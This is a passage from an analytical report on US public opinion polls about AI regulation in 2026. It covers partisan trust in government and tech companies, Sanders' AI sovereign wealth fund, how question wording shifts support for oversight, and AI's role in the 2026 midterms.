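Republicans and independents were evenly divided in 2026 over whether big government or Big Tech was the greater threat, so Democrats must have leaned toward Big Tech. If partisanship alone explained the answers, Democrats would have worried more about government, because Trump was running it. They may have seen the big technology companies as Trump's allies, or heard "big government" as a conservative complaint about taxes and welfare. Very conservative voters still considered big government the greater threat, by 11 points.

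The near-tie doesn't show how many voters fear both companies and government, and so have the best reason to want each to restrain the other. Many voters could fear both, or the country could be divided between two camps that each trust one side. A pollster could find out by asking people to rate each threat separately.

### Half of the stock in a public fund

On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a fund for the public. Verasight described the idea to its respondents that day and the next, telling half of them that Sanders had proposed it and the other half that "a Senator" had. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a difference about as large as chance could produce in samples this size. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

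This result may not show strong demand for a transfer of power from the companies to the state, because people could support the stock fund as a way to share the money without wanting it to control companies. Verasight asked only about "a fund owned by the American public", without specifying who would run it or whether it would have a vote in the companies' decisions. OpenAI has also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", which companies would fill with donated shares and which could pay citizens directly, according to Fortune (2026). The word "require" in Verasight's description rules out donations.

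Other evidence suggests that the money matters a great deal. Earlier in June, Verasight let people select any of several AI policies they would ask lawmakers to adopt. A tax that would pay a dividend came first, with 39.9% (Verasight, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). Such a tax would give the public some of the industry's income without giving anyone new power over what the companies build.

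Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would create an AI sovereign wealth fund, and a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions it considered harmful, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders has also written that the government would have equal representation on each company's board, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*.

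In principle, the commission and the private owners could each block the other, because the commission would hold half the votes and half the board seats. But private shareholders rarely all vote the same way, so the commission would need only a few of them to get its way. The bill also divides power within the government, since neither the president nor Congress could fill the commission alone. A person who feared concentrated power might approve of that, but respondents could not have learned about it from Verasight's question.

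Owning part of a company can also make a government less willing to restrain it. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have reason to remove regulations and suppress competition, because its own fund would grow with their profits. A regulator whose government depends on Nvidia's share price has the kind of conflict of interest that Madison wanted judges to be free of. The bill's supporters could reply that a government without a stake already faces pressure from the industry, and that voting shares at least give the public a direct way to stop a harmful decision. That is true, but the commission would have to vote against its own fund's financial interest to do so.

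When pollsters name the government as the owner, support is far lower. In CNBC's All-America poll of July 2026, only 19% of voters said it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, 49% said it wasn't and 32% were undecided, according to Opinion Today (2026). Excluding undecided voters, approval would be 28%, still about 40 points below the support for Sanders's idea. People evidently respond better to "the American public" as the owner than to "the federal government", even though somebody in government would have to vote the public's shares.

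CNBC asked about companies in general, and people may be more willing to support taking stock from AI companies than from others. The poll also came while the Trump administration was buying stakes in companies. The administration had made 30 deals worth a total of $27 billion since January 2025, Schena (2026) writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, and Vice President JD Vance had indicated in June that the White House would support taking stakes in AI companies too. Some opponents of government ownership may have been objecting to ownership by this administration in particular.

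An earlier poll shows that a specific case can be more popular than the general idea. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, yet 43% favored its purchase of a stake in the chipmaker Intel and 38% opposed it. But voters wanted the government to sell the shares as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%.

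## How party and question wording change support for AI oversight

Most Americans want more oversight of AI, whichever party they support and however pollsters phrase the question. Their trust in the government to provide it is much less stable, and the partisan gap in trust reversed after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. The size of the majority for oversight depends on the wording, mainly on the alternative the question offers.

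### Confidence in the regulator changed sides

In 2024 and again in February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the share with little or no confidence, as reported in Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
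|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of the government than Democrats under Biden and 13 points less doubtful under Trump. The partisan view predicts this reversal, and the parties' answers about divided government also reverse when the presidency changes hands. But doubt rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by only 9 among Republicans, and 61% of Republicans still had little confidence in a government run by their own party.

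The reversal had appeared by March 2025, two months into Trump's term. When Pew asked a similar question that month, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The new administration had had little time to build a record as a regulator, so many people were probably answering based on who was in charge. Fear of AI is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because by June 2025 half of each party felt more concerned than excited about it, and the Democratic figure had risen by only 5 points since 2023.

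The wider party gap in opinion of the companies is more surprising, because voters don't choose who runs OpenAI or Google. Between Pew's two surveys, the overall figure stayed at 59%, but the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. One likely reason is that the industry had grown close to Trump. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that big technology companies gave seven-figure sums to his inauguration and became the main funders of his White House ballroom. Democrats who see the companies and the administration as allies have little reason to expect either to restrain the other. Those who want checks may look to the courts or Congress instead.

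In Pew's 2026 results, 67% of adults doubted the government and 59% doubted the companies, so at least 26% must have doubted both. That minimum was 39% among Democrats and 14% among Republicans, compared with 13% and 30% in 2024. The group most likely to want limits on both therefore seems to have shifted from Republicans to Democrats when the White House changed parties.

### Wanting rules from a distrusted regulator

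Demand for regulation itself has been steadier, at least over a few months. In February and March 2026, 65% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% did, a change small enough to be due to chance. Majorities of both parties agreed each time, with the share going from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans.

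The Annenberg Public Policy Center has published two figures for independents in the first survey: 72% in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) and 61% in the full results released in August. The later release counts people who didn't state a party as independents, which may explain the difference. The sample included only about 160 independents, so neither figure is precise, though both are majorities.

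The first Annenberg survey and Pew's second one both began on 17 February. If they represent the same public, at least 51% of Democrats, 14% of Republicans and 32% of all adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and also doubted that it could do so effectively.

People can doubt their government's ability to regulate AI and still want AI regulated, just as someone can think the local fire department is slow and want a better one. They may also distrust the people now in office without distrusting regulators in general. In the March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, far more than trusted the United States to do so, while only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

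People who expect a regulator to go easy on the companies will want a tougher one, while people who expect it to abuse its power will want a court that can overrule it. Pew's word "effectively" covers the first worry much better than the second, so low confidence isn't in itself a sign that people want checks on the government. A Utah teacher expressed the first worry when she complained to the Associated Press in October that under Trump the country would "allow these companies to do whatever they want."

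The strong-authority view explains her complaint most easily, since she seems to want a government that will stand up to the industry. The balancing view implies that people who distrust the regulator would also want someone to watch it, but neither survey included a question about that.

The partisan view better explains who trusts the regulator than who wants more regulation. A Democrat who mainly wanted to restrain Trump would have no obvious reason to want his administration to regulate more. Democrats may have answered "too little" partly to criticize him, which would help explain why they chose it more often than Republicans did. But that can't explain why a majority of Republicans gave the same answer about a Republican government.

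Perceived danger seems to matter more than party, as the risk-control view predicts. In the first Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. That 40-point gap is much wider than the 24-point gap between the parties. The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the risk-control view, because it uses the two ends of a scale and only 7% of adults were at the optimistic end. Many of those optimists also wanted more regulation.

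The second Annenberg survey began four days after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. If the public were balancing, the share who said the government was doing too much should have risen, but it was 8% in both surveys. This counts only slightly against balancing, because most people hadn't followed the dispute, and those who had may not have considered one order to one company to be regulation.

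### What the alternative does to the answer

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Form of oversight | Alternative | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | None (support or oppose) | 71% | 13% |
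| A focus on safety review | A focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | A light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | None (support or oppose) | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by the government | None (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |

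The largest majority favored mandatory standards over the weakest alternative, no regulation, which would make users alone responsible for anything illegal done with AI. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from escaping human control, so it reminded people of the worst dangers just before they chose. Support for government-led standards was 16 points lower when the alternative was company-led standards, which also promise some safety. At least 16% of voters therefore preferred mandatory standards to none but did not choose the government to lead them.

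The stated purpose of oversight may matter too. Among the three proposals that voters could simply support or oppose, safety testing polled 12 points higher than national-security testing. The proposals may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which the purpose of a rule mattered more to people than who developed it.

The alternative offered had its largest effect on a question about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% wanted it when the other choice was mandatory standards. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban only when the alternative was no rules. Loyal partisans similarly settle for split control of government in surveys. A pollster who compared the ban only with no regulation could have reported that most Americans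 want to stop the development of more powerful AI.

Neither the eight questions nor the statement about a guaranteed off switch offered divided control. The off-switch statement got the poll's highest figure, 86%. Another statement combined the ideas that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. The 84% who agreed may have included people who were worried about the risk but did not particularly want Congress to take that role.

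One question in the poll did let voters divide power between the states and Washington. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law and 20% would let them set their own rules with no such limit. The institute adds the last two figures and accurately reports that 70% want states to keep some authority, but most of those people chose an arrangement that Congress could end by passing a law. Only a fifth of voters clearly wanted a lasting division of power. This weakens the evidence from the Tech Oversight Project's January poll on state AI laws, which had no temporary option.

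### Naming a cost, or a politician

Pollsters can also test support for regulation by presenting it as a tradeoff. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the country's lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, and even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it.

In March 2025, Change Research had found that majorities in every party supported stricter rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive globally. Republican support may have weakened since then, or Republicans may find China more alarming than lost competitiveness. The two polls can't separate these explanations, because the wording and the year both changed.

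Voters in the 2025 survey chose safety even though a majority also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's progress. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll that didn't make people choose between the two goals, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

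Support for strict rules therefore holds even when people are told of a serious downside, so it is more than a casual preference. But the downside Change Research named was a loss of national advantage. Someone who wants checks and balances has to accept instead that a court or a company will sometimes stop the regulator from doing something they like. A voter might gladly give up the lead over China for safety and still refuse to let OpenAI challenge a safety order. Pollsters have tested how much people would give up for safety, but not for divided control.

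Naming politicians changes the answers far more than naming China does. The AI Policy Institute asked about policies, and the parties differed most on export controls, by 11 points. When respondents to the first Annenberg survey were asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. In the same survey, the parties were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. In the polls about Anthropic and the Pentagon, the parties were also furthest apart when the question named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

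Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg center, sees the answers about Harris as a sign that AI is unusually free of partisanship. He has a point, because the gap between the parties was narrower than on any other issue tested, including immigration and the economy, and 22% of each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump. But a 65-point gap is still very large. People in both parties largely agree about the rules but disagree about who should be in charge of them. This is discouraging for public demand for checks and balances, because that demand is about who holds power.

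### How much AI mattered in November 2026

A widespread opinion can still have little effect on an election. In the October AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so voters worried about AI may not have known which party to choose.

AI was nevertheless a much bigger part of the campaign than ever before. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates from both parties who campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Tech Oversight counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertising about holding technology companies to account, whereas from 2020 to 2024 Democrats and their allies had run only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. The group campaigns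 against the industry and wants Democrats to keep using this message, but the increase is too large to be explained by how it counted.

Whether AI appears to have moved votes also depends on the question pollsters ask. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3% of voters in an NBC poll shortly before the election named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. But in NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

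Both figures can be right. AI probably mattered to many voters but decided few votes. The first question allowed only one answer, and someone angry about an electricity bill would probably have named the cost of living rather than AI. The second question mentioned AI and let voters call any number of issues important.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI didn't seem to decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, added that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and corruption. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about technology.

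The advertising evidence is inconclusive. Campaigns test their messages before paying for them, which suggests that attacks on technology companies tested well. But operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were working badly, and Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republican candidates had turned against data centers too, leaving Democrats with little to set them apart. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the message.

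The parties differ more on data centers than on any other part of the AI debate. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 for AI skeptics to 5 for AI boosters. The parties' averages were close on safety and on regulation, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, although AP-NORC had found no clear advantage for either party on AI in general. Voters may have noticed how far apart the parties are on data centers, which could explain the Democrats' advantage, but Climate Power had an interest in the result.

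Opposition to new data centers nearby also rose quickly between the two Annenberg surveys, from 49% to 61% overall and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, while demand for regulation barely changed. Most Republican voters in November opposed having a data center in their community but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A dispute about whether judges should review a regulator's orders is even less likely to turn them against their party.

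Local ballot measures let people vote on data centers without abandoning their party, and voters approved limits in 40 of 41 cases. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers connect these results with the Democratic victory. Their August survey points to motives that have little to do with control of AI. When asked to explain their views on data centers in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, such as water loss, and 15% mentioned damage to their quality of life, such as noise.

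A local measure is a real check because it lets residents stop a company. But like the AI Policy Institute's question about a ban, it usually offers only a choice between a restriction and no restriction. Some of these voters might have accepted a data center with safety rules, which were more popular than a ban in the institute's poll.

The election may still lead to more checks on how the government uses its power over AI. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine the Commerce Department's chip export decisions, the military's use of AI, and how developers test their models. Hashim thinks Congress may also require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Voters who were thinking mostly about prices may therefore have given the country both a stronger AI regulator and a Congress willing to investigate it.
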